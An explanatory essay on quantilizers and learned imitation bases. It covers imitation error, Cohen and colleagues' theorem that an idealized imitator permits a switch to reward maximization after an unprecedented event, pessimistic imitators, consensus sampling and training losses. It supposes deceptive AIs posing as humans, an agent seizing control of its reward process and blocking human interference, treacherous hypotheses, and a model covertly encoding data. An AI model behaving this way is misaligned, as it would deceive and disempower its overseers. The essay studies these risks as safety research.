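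A quantilizer may select imitation errors because its score is least reliable on unusual outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n sampling, attributes the method's weakness to reward models that match true quality only on a language model's typical samples. Imitation errors are often atypical, and even if the reward model misjudges them at random, selection keeps the ones it overrates. The paper proposes lowering the score of responses about which the reward model is uncertain, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. This could remove many errors from the top-scoring slice, but errors that the reward model confidently overrates would remain.

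Another repair would be to discard the top of the ranking and keep a slice a little lower down. This removes the errors if they all sit in the top 0.01%. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* doubted that aiming lower would help much in practice, because the lower region would probably contain bad actions too. The worst-case bound supports this doubt, since the same 1/q cap applies to any slice of width q, wherever it lies. A lower slice also has a lower score.

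### Asking for unusually able people

Some errors might also score well because they come from very capable behaviour, as when Jermyn imagines a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn expects such non-human outputs to become more likely as the builder selects increasingly unlikely writers, and is unsure how to avoid them.

Even a perfect imitation would carry some risk, because a prompt for a good person may produce someone who wrongly believes they are good. The risk of a deceptive AI, however, comes from imitation error.

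Suppose one output in a million comes from the model playing a deceptive AI, and the rest are human-like. The builder requires a score that only one human-like output in ten million reaches, but half of the deceptive ones do. Among all outputs, human-like successes then have a probability of about 0.0000001 and deceptive successes a probability of 0.0000005. Five out of six outputs that reach the score are therefore deceptive, compared with one in a million in the base distribution. At q = 0.01, at most one output in 10,000 would be deceptive.

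A commenter under the post suggested asking the model only for the work of a fairly good biologist, while repeatedly training it on its own outputs so that the standard for "fairly good" gradually rises. Jermyn agreed that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from human-like to AI-like behaviour, but did not find this very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from an average person to a very dangerous model.

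Jermyn's argument doesn't establish how much probability a language model assigns to a deceptive AI. If that probability is one in a trillion, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 raises it to at most one in ten billion, which is below the disaster rate of the people in the running example. The argument is therefore strongest when q is very small or when the prompt itself selects for unusual writers.

### Variety that comes from the model's ignorance

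Errors also matter for the dilemma about variety. If the predictor is accurate, the quantilizer has little to select from. A poor predictor produces more variety, but much of the extra variety is prediction error.

Suppose a person in a given situation would take the same action 99.9% of the time, and the imitation has an error mass of 0.0001 as before. At q = 0.01, the slice can contain at most about 10% human alternatives and 1% errors, so the usual action fills at least 89%. Selection then changes the decision in at most 11% of cases. At that limit, about one changed decision in eleven is an error. A less accurate model would add more alternatives, but the additional ones would all be errors.

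One suggestion is for the person to deliberately choose at random, though it isn't clear how to do this usefully. Varying the person's starting conditions looks more promising, since people miss many good plans because they never think of them. This variety would be genuinely human, provided the model correctly predicts what people would do in each case. Long pieces of work also contain much more human variety than single choices, since nobody could predict an essay word for word. The dilemma therefore seems most serious for single decisions that people nearly always make the same way.

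The probabilities in every learned imitation are ambiguous. If a model gives an action a probability of one in a thousand, people may take that action once in a thousand times, or the model may assign a 99.9% probability to people never taking it. A quantilizer treats both cases the same way.

### Why a careful imitator leaves room for odd behaviour

Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about this second kind of probability. They consider an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It starts with every program that predicts what comes next and gives a program of length ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. It then observes trusted people taking actions, reweights the programs by how well they predicted those actions, and averages their forecasts.

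The agent tries to maximize a utility function U while keeping its lifetime KL divergence from the imitator below some limit. The concern is cases where U is imperfect and near-maximal utility is dangerous. For example, an agent that earns reward might get the most by taking control of the process that sets its reward and stopping people from interfering.

For any event E that has never happened before and any program ν in the imitator's collection, there is a second program ν′ that copies ν until E happens and then switches to a policy that nearly maximizes U. In the paper's example, E is that the agent's next action will probably cause an email to reach the White House.

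The second program is longer because it needs code to recognize E and compute U, a search procedure, and a number specifying how close to the maximum the policy must come. If these additions require at most Δ bits, the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^−Δ times that of ν.

Past data cannot change this ratio because E has never happened, so ν and ν′ have made identical predictions about every action so far. For example, records with no power cut fit "do what the operator does" and "do what the operator does until the first power cut, then maximize reward" equally well. The imitator gives the first rule more weight only because it is shorter.

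The same reasoning applies to every program in the collection, so when E happens, programs that switch hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. From then on, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The KL divergence from that policy to the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits. This bound is Theorem 1, and it holds however safe the people were. Even if they would never behave this way, the imitator has no data from after E that would rule this behavior out.

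A limit on lifetime KL divergence also lets the agent imitate people, adding no divergence, until a simple unprecedented event occurs. It can then use all the divergence the limit allows to switch to different behavior.

### Why more data helps so slowly

More data improves the imitator to some extent. As the record grows, the simplest events have already happened, so a new event takes more code to describe and Δ increases. Cohen and colleagues invite readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of their last month with the simplest one in their second month of life.

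Their Proposition 2 shows how slow this improvement is. It concerns the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come, meaning the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event. This complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data.

The proof uses the event "this is time step T", which is always unprecedented when it occurs. Describing this event takes about as many bits as describing the number T, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, ten to the power of a billion has a shorter description than most ten-digit numbers. So however long the record is, some later time step has a short description.

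This proof does not fully support the practical warning, because the simple time step may be so far in the future that no real agent would reach it. The paper supports the warning with a comparison to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. That seems a better reason for concern than the proof's distant time steps. Later work tries to exclude such behaviour directly. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the optimizing policy is never the first to trigger a given simple event, if one parameter is large enough.

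Readers discussing *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong questioned whether imitation is the weak point. One argued that if an agent can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, an imitator can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that reward may generalize further than behaviour. People can recognize that someone has won a chess game or cured malaria even when they would not have taken the same steps themselves.

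The theorem is compatible with the first reader's point. The programs that carry on as before are shorter than those that switch, and together they may hold nearly all the weight. Ordinary samples from the imitator could therefore be normal almost every time, even after E. The small remainder becomes dangerous when an agent searches for it, so the danger depends on how strongly the agent selects.

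### Whether the theorem reaches quantilizers

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization as a closely related approach, but they state Theorem 1 only for KL divergence, which doesn't cap the density ratio. Their proof, however, establishes something stronger on the way to the theorem. If π* is the near-optimal policy and ξ is the imitator, then for every sequence of actions *a* after the event,

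ξ(a) > 2^−Δ · π*(a).

The density ratio π*(a)/ξ(a) is therefore below 2^Δ for every sequence, whatever the agent observes along the way.

The following step is not in the paper. A quantilizer's cap allows density ratios of up to 1/q, so the near-optimal policy π* satisfies the cap if q is at most 2^−Δ. The quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy utility of any rule that satisfies the cap. If it chooses once among whole sequences of actions, with the cap applied to each sequence, it therefore scores at least as well as π*. If scores that high require dangerous behaviour, the quantilizer behaves dangerously.

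Taylor's theorem still holds in this case, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the imitator's. But the imitator gives the dangerous policy a probability of about 2^−Δ or more, and dividing by a similarly small q can raise that probability to 1.

### Selection measured in bits

The condition q ≤ 2^−Δ is equivalent to log2(1/q) ≥ Δ, where log2(1/q) measures selection in bits. It is about 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and about 20 at q = one in a million. On one reading, a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can use only this many bits to specify its plan.

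One half of the equivalence assumes that the base favours short descriptions, so that every n-bit plan has a probability of at least about 2^−n, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with q that small then has to choose the best n-bit plan or something that scores at least as well on average. The other half uses a fixed, pseudo-random list of plans from the base. About one plan in 2^n belongs to the top 2^−n, so one probably appears within a small multiple of 2^n entries. An optimizer can specify that plan by its position in the list, which takes about n bits plus a constant.

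On this reading, quantilizers can look no better than an old proposal to keep an AI safe by restricting its output. Even a short message may be enough to start something dangerous, for example by specifying a small program that then causes the harm.

However, the two halves need different assumptions about the base. Finding a good plan in a list works for any base, including real people. With people as the base, 6.6 bits pick one plan out of about a hundred human plans, which is quite modest. The claim that a quantilizer can match any short plan requires a base that gives every short plan some probability. People don't do this, since nobody would carry out some plans that are easy to describe. The idealized imitator does, because it includes every program and favours the short ones. The comparison with a bounded optimizer is therefore much more worrying for this kind of imitator than for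 the people it imitates.

### What remains at a moderate quantile

At q = 0.01, Theorem 1 puts a near-optimal policy within the quantilizer's cap only if Δ is at most 6.6 bits. A planning program can't plausibly be that short, since 6.6 bits is less than one character of ordinary computer text. When Δ is larger, the switching programs still provide an error mass of at least 2^−Δ, and the ε/q rule applies to it.

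Suppose q = 0.01, and the near-optimal policy always causes a disaster of cost 1,000,000 and ranks above everything people do. With Δ = 20, the switching programs have a weight of about one in a million, the same as the catastrophic errors in the running example, and they add about 95 to the expected cost. With Δ = 30, their weight is about one in a billion, equal to people's own disaster rate, and they add about 0.09. With Δ = 100, the amount they add is negligible.

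These figures give some support to defenders of the guarantee. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary code, and specifying a search procedure, an event and a utility function would normally take far more. The paper calls the constant for the search procedure small, but even a 100-character program takes up 800 bits. For a single selection at q = 0.01, then, the switching programs probably add almost nothing to the expected cost.

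But 2^−Δ is a lower bound on the imitation's error mass, which could be much larger. The proof counts only programs that switch to a near-optimal policy after one particular event. Many other programs would depart from human behaviour in a new situation, and they could outrank people without being optimal. If a predictor already contains a planning procedure because it had to model people who plan, it might also take only a few more bits to misuse that procedure.

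It is also unclear how closely real models resemble the ideal. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but acknowledge that results from this theory may not hold in practice. In their experiment, a fine-tuned language model that played a teacher drifted towards saying nothing. Silence takes much less code to describe than planning does, and an imitator could easily give such simple behaviour enough probability for a moderate quantile to select it.

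## The case for an imitation that errs on the low side

Critics of learned base distributions worry about actions that a model takes more often than people do. The guarantee still holds when the model takes an action less often than people do. Instead of trying to copy people exactly, a designer could therefore look for an imitation that never assigns an action too much probability, even if it assigns many actions too little.

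### Why underestimates are harmless

A learned imitation is pessimistic if the probability m(a) it gives each action *a* is no higher than the human probability h(a). The human probabilities add up to 1, so the model's add up to a total M that is usually less than 1, and the remaining 1 − M is not assigned to any action.

As long as M is at least q, a quantilizer can select from it in the usual way, and no action exceeds the cap that a quantilizer built on real people would have:

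Q(a) ≤ m(a)/q ≤ h(a)/q.

Multiplying by c(a) and summing over actions gives an expected cost of at most people's expected cost divided by q. In the running example, this bound is 0.1 at q = 0.01, however poor the imitation is in other ways. The bound doesn't depend on the largest possible cost. If people never take some action, h(a) and m(a) are both zero, and the quantilizer can't select it.

If M is smaller than q, the agent can't collect a total probability of q. It can still take each action with probability m(a)/q and leave the decision to a person the rest of the time. The person's decisions add at most the ordinary expected cost of human decisions, so the bound in the example rises from 0.1 to at most 0.101.

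A designer who wants an ordinary distribution might divide every m(a) by M, so that the total is 1, and then quantilize as usual. This weakens the bound to people's expected cost divided by q·M. The bound doubles to 0.2 if half the probability was missing and rises to 10 if 99% was missing.

Pessimism can reduce expected proxy utility. A quantilizer built on the human distribution h has the highest expected score of any rule that keeps the probability of each action a at or below h(a)/q. The pessimistic version also obeys that cap, so it can't score higher. It scores lower whenever the imitation gives too little probability to the best things people do. This may happen often, since rare and inventive actions appear least in the training data.

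### Taking the lowest of several predictions

Nobody can check m(a) ≤ h(a) directly, because h is unknown. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) construct an imitator that satisfies the inequality with high probability. Like the Bayesian imitator the critics study, it weighs hypotheses about a human demonstrator's policy by how well they predict the demonstrator's actions.

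The imitator ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps the leading ones. A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small threshold that the designer chooses. The imitator then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any leading hypothesis gives it, instead of averaging all the hypotheses' predictions. When the leading hypotheses give different probabilities, these lowest values add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do.

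The table shows an invented case with three hypotheses and four actions, with the actions ordered from lowest to highest proxy utility. The second hypothesis is true, although the data so far favour the first.

| Action | First hypothesis (weight 0.6) | Second, true (weight 0.3) | Third (weight 0.1) | Bayesian average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
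| Good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Excellent | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Disastrous | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

With α = 0.05, all three hypotheses are leading. Without selection, the pessimistic imitator would act by itself 85% of the time and ask for help the other 15%. The next table shows what a quantilizer at q = 0.2 does with each possible base.

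| Base | Good | Excellent | Disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Bayesian average | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Lowest values | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lowest values, rescaled to total 1 | 41% | 59% | 0% |

With the Bayesian average, the quantilizer chooses a disastrous action in one decision in twenty because a hypothesis with a tenth of the weight says people sometimes take it. People never do, and if the disaster's harm is 1,000,000, the expected harm is 50,000. Using the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives each action removes the disaster, because one of those hypotheses rules it out. In this example, the pessimistic quantilizer happens to match a quantilizer built on the true human distribution. Rescaling the lowest probabilities to sum to 1 would raise the excellent action to 59%, above the 50% that the human cap allows. If the first hypothesis had given the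 excellent action only 5%, the pessimistic quantilizer would have chosen it half as often as it should.

At α = 0.5, the leading group contains only the first hypothesis, whose 15% for the excellent action exceeds the true 10%. The quantilizer would then choose that action 75% of the time and exceed the cap. A smaller α is safer because it can add hypotheses to the leading group, and each addition can only lower the values. One accurate hypothesis in the group is enough to protect the bound.

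Because the method takes the minimum probability across the group, programs that copy people until an unprecedented event and then switch cannot make an action more likely, provided the true demonstrator is also in the group.

### What keeps the true demonstrator in the group

If the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses, with prior weight w, and α is less than δ·w, then the true demonstrator stays in the leading group for the imitator's whole lifetime with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the chance of failure that the designer will accept.

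A hypothesis outside the group has a weight below α, because the weights sum to at most 1. The true hypothesis can therefore leave the group only if 1 divided by its weight exceeds 1/α. This reciprocal starts at 1/w, is never negative, and doesn't rise on average when the data come from the true hypothesis. Its chance of ever exceeding 1/α is therefore at most (1/w)/(1/α) = α/w, so the chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves the group is also at most α/w, which is less than δ.

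*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which shares two authors with the imitation paper, applies this result to agents with a KL penalty. By its Theorem 4, if an agent's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at most b, its divergence from the demonstrator is also at most b while the truth is in the leading group. This follows because lowering the base probabilities can only raise the log density ratios. The paper doesn't treat quantilizers, but the quantilizer derivation needs the same inequality between imitator and demonstrator, ν(a) ≤ μ(a).

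The failure chance δ brings the largest possible cost back into the calculation. If the truth drops out, nothing limits what the agent does, so the full bound is

people's expected cost / q + δ·C.

With C = 1,000,000, keeping the second term to 0.1 requires a δ of one in ten million. If the true demonstrator's prior weight is one in a million, α must be below one in ten trillion. Up to 1/α hypotheses can lead at once, so the imitator may have to compare ten trillion predictions for each action. Still, δ covers the whole lifetime, and a designer can reduce it by choosing a smaller α, without collecting any data about disasters, whereas the earlier margin arguments needed tests sensitive enough to detect events as rare as the disaster itself.

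The condition that the true model of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses is harder to meet. Cohen and colleagues concede that any computational model of a person will differ from the real one, but suggest that a good enough approximation would plausibly keep bad events unlikely. The density-ratio bound makes this more precise. If the leading hypotheses include an approximation that gives no costly action more than R times its human probability, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most R/q times that of people. If the approximation gives some probability to a costly action that people never take, another leading hypothesis may still give it zero.

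### How often it has to ask

In a toy experiment in the imitation paper, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature to appear with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client quits if some other pattern of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than their own.

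With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Requests arrive in only three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help on about 4% of requests. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the leading hypotheses assigned one recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The imitator used the lowest, 0.11, which was half the probability assigned by the best-supported hypothesis.

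The theory is much less encouraging about numbers. Theorem 1 of the paper puts a limit on the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probabilities of asking:

expected sum ≤ (number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, asking becomes rare, though it may never stop. An imitator that asks with probability 1/√t at step t satisfies the theorem and would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps. If all the demonstrators in the toy example start with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The cubes of 32,768 probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768, so the theorem doesn't restrict that experiment. The authors call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

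The result about long runs has the same weakness. Even an imitator that never gives an action more probability than a person would can make it happen more often, because the imitator sometimes asks a person, who may also choose it. In the worked case, the imitator takes the excellent action 10% of the time on its own, and questions add 1.5 percentage points, for a total of 11.5% against 10% for people alone. These excesses can build up over a long run. Theorem 5 shows that an event the demonstrator would make very unlikely remains unlikely under the imitator, assuming the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. But with the toy example's values, the theorem is useful only for events with a probability below roughly e to the power −6 × 10¹⁹. The cap on a single quantilized decision doesn't depend on this theorem.

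A quantilizer may also need less help than a plain imitator. At q = 0.01, it has to ask for help only if the leading hypotheses agree on less than 1% of the probability. But it learns nothing from decisions it makes alone, so rival hypotheses take longer to rule out and keep the probabilities of good actions low in the meantime.

In an unfamiliar situation, the hypotheses may not agree on any action, so *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* allows its agent to refuse to act. It suggests giving interrupted sequences zero utility so that the agent acts whenever it can. The paper describes continuing human oversight as a possibly significant drawback. It also says that nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently, and that no leading language model was trained this way.

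### Hypotheses that wait to betray

Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the method as a way to limit what a hostile hypothesis could accomplish. The discussion mainly concerned treacherous hypotheses, which predict the demonstrator perfectly until some chosen moment and then predict something harmful. If the true hypothesis is in the leading group, the imitator asks for help at that moment, and the human's answer is evidence against the treacherous hypothesis. Each betrayal therefore leads to a request for help, and participants disagreed about how many requests there would be.

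Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, constructed a hard case with N decisions and N hypotheses, one of which is correct. At one unknown decision, all the wrong hypotheses imply the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, only one wrong hypothesis conflicts with the right action. The agent can't tell which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows like 1 divided by the correct hypothesis's prior weight, which Christiano guessed was below 2 to the power −10¹⁴.

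Cohen agreed that the worst case was at least that bad but thought it "pretty preposterous" as a picture of real learning. Most wrong hypotheses make mistakes early. If each observation eliminates half of the rival weight, a hundred observations can raise the truth's prior weight from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to a substantial share. The imitation paper similarly suggests starting with a long period of pure observation. After that, the remaining rivals are treacherous hypotheses that predict well, and the risk depends on their combined weight relative to the truth's.

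Christiano and Cohen disagreed mainly about that ratio. In the fuller text of the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if the intended model took 100 more bits to describe than an effective traitor, even when both run to a trillion bits. About 2¹⁰⁰ traitors could then be simpler than the intended model, and asking a question for each would be hopeless. Cohen expected the traitor to take more bits, since it has to compute both what the human would do and when to betray. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program might generate a detailed model of a human and run it, just as a small compressed file can unpack into a large one.

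Neither side had a way to measure the ratio. If Christiano is right, the pessimistic imitator is still safe as long as α is small enough, but it makes so many queries that nobody would use it. The dispute is therefore more about whether the method is practical than about whether the inequality holds.

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, sketched a rule under which the agent asks fewer questions, in a simpler setting with two actions and a predictable human. The agent acts when the hypotheses favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than the total weight of all the traitors, or when no surviving hypothesis favours the other. Each early question eliminates about half of the remaining weight, and each later one removes at least one hypothesis. If the traitors together have at most a thousandth of the weight and the truth has at least a millionth, the agent asks about 10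 early questions and up to roughly 1,000 later ones. Christiano accepted the calculation for that setting, but he still gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also worried that many such systems might all stop to ask at the same moment.

Evan Hubinger (evhub) first objected that the paper assumed away the real difficulty, because developers can't guarantee that a trained network is a Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew this objection after another commenter explained that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. He became more enthusiastic about the work but kept a narrower objection, that ordinary training searches locally and ends with one network, the easiest to find that performs well. It doesn't keep a list of rival models whose lowest prediction could be used.

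In a later article, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and colleagues, and explain why they think each is wrong. Even if they are right, a safe imitator does not guarantee a safe quantilizer, because a probability of harmful actions too small to matter in the imitator can matter once the quantilizer selects among those actions.

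### Substitutes that designers can build today

Several cheaper methods secure a weaker inequality, or the same one under a different assumption.

| Method | What it secures | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | No remaining action is more than twice as probable as under people | The model overrates no action by more than a known amount, and the cut-off is twice that amount |
| Lowest value across an ensemble | The value is no higher than people's probability | At least one model in the ensemble doesn't overrate the action |
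| Consensus sampling | No output is more than R times as probable as under the safe models on average | At least s of the k models are safe |

Truncation sampling is the simplest way to make an imitation err on the low side. The developer drops every next word whose probability under the language model is below some cut-off. Suppose the model's probability m(a) for an action a exceeds the human probability h(a) by at most η. If the developer applies a cut-off of 2η to actions, every remaining action has h(a) ≥ m(a) − η ≥ m(a)/2. A quantilizer that collects probability q from the remaining actions then has an expected cost at most 2/q times that of people.

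Truncation works better than it may seem when the menu of options is short. With η = 0.001, it leaves only actions that people take more than once in a thousand decisions. People in the running example cause a disaster only once in a billion decisions, so truncation removes every disastrous action even though the margin is much larger than the disaster rate. But the margin has to hold in the situation at hand, and it fails if the model confidently gives a harmful action a 5% probability in some novel case. Truncation also removes rare but excellent human actions. And because any long text has a tiny probability as a whole, developers truncate word by word, but a harmful text may still consist entirely of ordinary words.

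A developer can approximate the pessimistic method with a handful of hypotheses by training an ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately on the same task. The imitation then uses the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to each action, so the inequality fails for an action only if every model overestimates its probability. If five models each overestimate the probability of some harmful action in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, all five do so in one case in 100,000. This rises to one case in ten if they all make the same errors.

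Kosoy suggested getting such a group by training from different random starting points. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process behave very similarly and probably vary less as they grow larger. The imitation paper reviews experiments with more positive results. In work by Menda and colleagues from 2019, an imitator that deferred to the demonstrator when members of its ensemble disagreed was more robust. Those experiments used environments that restart after a mistake. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but is reluctant to endorse them where a catastrophe is possible. It asks for a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important kind of hypothesis that fits the data. This caution seems justified, since networks that share a blind spot would agree confidently, and the imitator would not defer to the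 demonstrator.

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) present a method, with a proof, for using models that may be hostile. The designer has k models and believes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and looks up the probability each of the k models assigns to it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rounds without an acceptance, it abstains.

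In a single round, the chance of returning an output is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which is at most the average over the safe models. Over R rounds the chance is at most R times as large, so the expected harm is at most R times the safe models' average harm. With s = 1, the algorithm uses the lowest probability across all the models, as in the ensemble method. One safe model is then enough for the bound, but a hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain.

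The bound is relative to the safe models, so a designer still has to show that those models are about as harmless as people. The same bound would cover an agent that runs all R rounds and returns the accepted output with the highest score, instead of the first accepted output, though the paper doesn't discuss this change. Much as with best-of-n sampling, the bound would hold because an output must be accepted at least once to be returned, and the chance of that is still at most R times the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it.

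The chance of abstaining depends on how much the safe models overlap, meaning how much probability they place on the same outputs. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Reducing that bound to 1% takes 44 rounds, and the harm can then be up to 44 times the safe models' average.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on an image model with three sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an encoded picture, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. However, the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Separately trained language models may overlap very little, and their overlap can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer. This is much less of a problem for short answers, such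 as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. The algorithm also doesn't filter out failures that many models share, such as harmful responses to a prompt that defeats the safety training of all of them.

One proposal for increasing overlap is to steer all the models towards the output of a small, weaker model, restricted to valid answers such as correct proofs. Like a prompt, this restriction selects some outputs over others. If the small model produces a valid proof once in a million attempts, the restriction makes each valid proof a million times as probable.

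Another response is to answer where consensus sampling would abstain. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) includes a variant that stores the rejected outputs and, if every round fails, flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of them. This breaks the cap. Suppose there are three models and one round, and a hostile model always produces a harmful output that the two safe models never would. That output is drawn a third of the time and rejected by the acceptance test, but the coin flip returns it in half of those cases, so it appears one time in six.

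## How imitation training treats rare behaviour

Ordinary imitation training optimises the average fit to what people did, with no preference for underestimating the probability of harmful actions. Whether the guarantee holds therefore depends first on how well the model reproduces rare, harmful human behaviour.

### What the training loss registers

Developers train most imitations to predict. The model sees a situation that a person faced, gives a probability to each possible action, and receives a loss of −ln m(a), where *a* is what the person did. Averaged over human behaviour, this loss equals

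entropy of h + KL(h‖m).

The entropy measures how varied people's actions are and doesn't depend on the model. Training can therefore lower the average loss only by lowering KL(h‖m), which is an average over the actions people take.

The imitation that is 99.99% human gives every human action 0.9999 times its true probability, so its loss exceeds the minimum by −ln 0.9999, or about 0.0001 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If a model instead gave the rarest 1% of human behaviour only a tenth of its true probability, its loss would exceed the minimum by 0.014 nats, about 140 times as much. The excess loss of 0.0001 nats is the same whether the imitation's errors are garbled sentences or catastrophes. Neither appears in the human data, so they affect the loss only by taking probability away from human actions.

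Disasters that people cause only very rarely have almost no effect on the loss either. If people cause a disaster with a small probability p and the model causes it R times as often, the extra loss is about p·(R − 1 − ln R). The table applies this formula to the running example, where p is one in a billion.

| Model's disaster rate, relative to people's | Cost bound at q = 0.01 | Extra loss, in billionths of a nat |
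|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 100 | 992 |
| 10 times | 1 | 6.7 |
| One tenth | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| One thousandth | 0.0001 | 5.9 |

Ruling out something people do can raise this loss without limit, while adding a little foreign behaviour raises it only by about the probability added. The loss is commonly summarized as penalizing omissions heavily and additions lightly, which is right at these extremes but not in the table. There, giving the disaster too much probability raises the loss more than giving it too little by the same factor, though both increases are negligible. Across the table, the bound varies by a factor of a million but the loss varies by less than a millionth of a nat, so what a model does about such rare acts must come almost entirely from how it generalizes from more common behaviour.

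A designer can't determine these amounts from a training curve. Fan Chen, Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that KL(h‖m) generally can't be estimated, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the data source. The measured loss is only an upper limit on it. An average loss of 2.3 nats might be all human variety, or 2.2999 nats of variety and 0.0001 nats of error.

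### Training in the other direction

A low loss doesn't ensure that an agent kept close to the imitation is also close to people. KL(agent‖people) can be infinite, as the critics' example of an action that people never take showed. Proposition 1 of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that this can happen however small KL(people‖imitation) and KL(agent‖imitation) are.

Training on the divergence in the other direction, KL(m‖h), which averages over what the model does, would expose actions that people never take, because the divergence is infinite if the model ever takes them. It would do much less to expose actions that people take very rarely. If people cause the disaster once in a billion decisions and the model once in a million, KL(m‖h) is about 0.000006 nats, which is six times the divergence in the usual direction but still far too small to matter in training. Computing KL(m‖h)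 would also require the human probability of every action the model proposes, and records of human behaviour don't contain that.

### What the theory of behaviour cloning guarantees

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that the clone converges to the expert as measured by KL(expert‖clone), the direction that training minimises. With S situations, A actions per situation, H steps per episode and N recorded episodes, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to S·A·H/N. A matching lower bound shows this rate is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

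For a single choice among ten actions, with a million recorded decisions, the formula limits the gap to about 0.04 nats with 95% confidence. That sounds excellent. However, the method behind the result gives each action the probability

(times the expert took it + 1) / (times the situation occurred + A).

An action that the expert never took in a million decisions therefore gets a probability of about one in a million. If that action is a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000,000, the clone's expected cost is about 1 and the bound at q = 0.01 is about 100, the same as for the imitation with an error mass of 0.0001. Lowering the probability to one in a billion would take a billion recorded decisions.

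The formula includes the extra 1 because the general theorem assumes that every candidate policy gives every action some minimum probability. Without that minimum, KL(expert‖clone) would be infinite if the clone gave zero probability to an action the expert takes. The clone keeps this divergence small by giving some probability even to actions the expert may never take, and a quantilizer can select those actions.

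Without the extra 1, the clone instead uses the recorded frequencies as they are, so it gives probability zero to anything missing from the records. Fan Chen and colleagues use a two-outcome version of this case to show that the expected KL divergence can be infinite. In a small dataset, the rarer outcome may never appear, and the best-fitting model then excludes it, which is enough to make the expected divergence infinite.

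Raw frequencies work rather well for a quantilizer, though, because they are correct on average. Suppose people cause a disaster once in a billion decisions and a designer records a million decisions. In about 999 of every 1,000 such datasets, no disaster appears and the clone never causes one. In the remaining dataset, the disaster appears once and the clone causes it with probability one in a million. Averaged over all possible datasets, the clone's probability of disaster is still one in a billion. The same holds for every action, including rare ones, so the expected cost of a quantilizer that selects from raw frequencies, averaged over possible datasets, is at most people's expected cost divided by q.

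Raw frequencies give no estimate for a situation that isn't in the records, which is why designers want a trained model. But once a model uses what people did in one situation to predict what they will do in another, its probabilities no longer equal the human probabilities on average.

### Covering human behaviour without adding to it

Fan Chen and colleagues offer a more detailed guarantee for next-word prediction. Their measure, the coverage profile, is the share of the source's outputs that the model makes at least N times less probable than the source does:

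Cov_N = P[ h(a)/m(a) ≥ N ], with *a* drawn from h.

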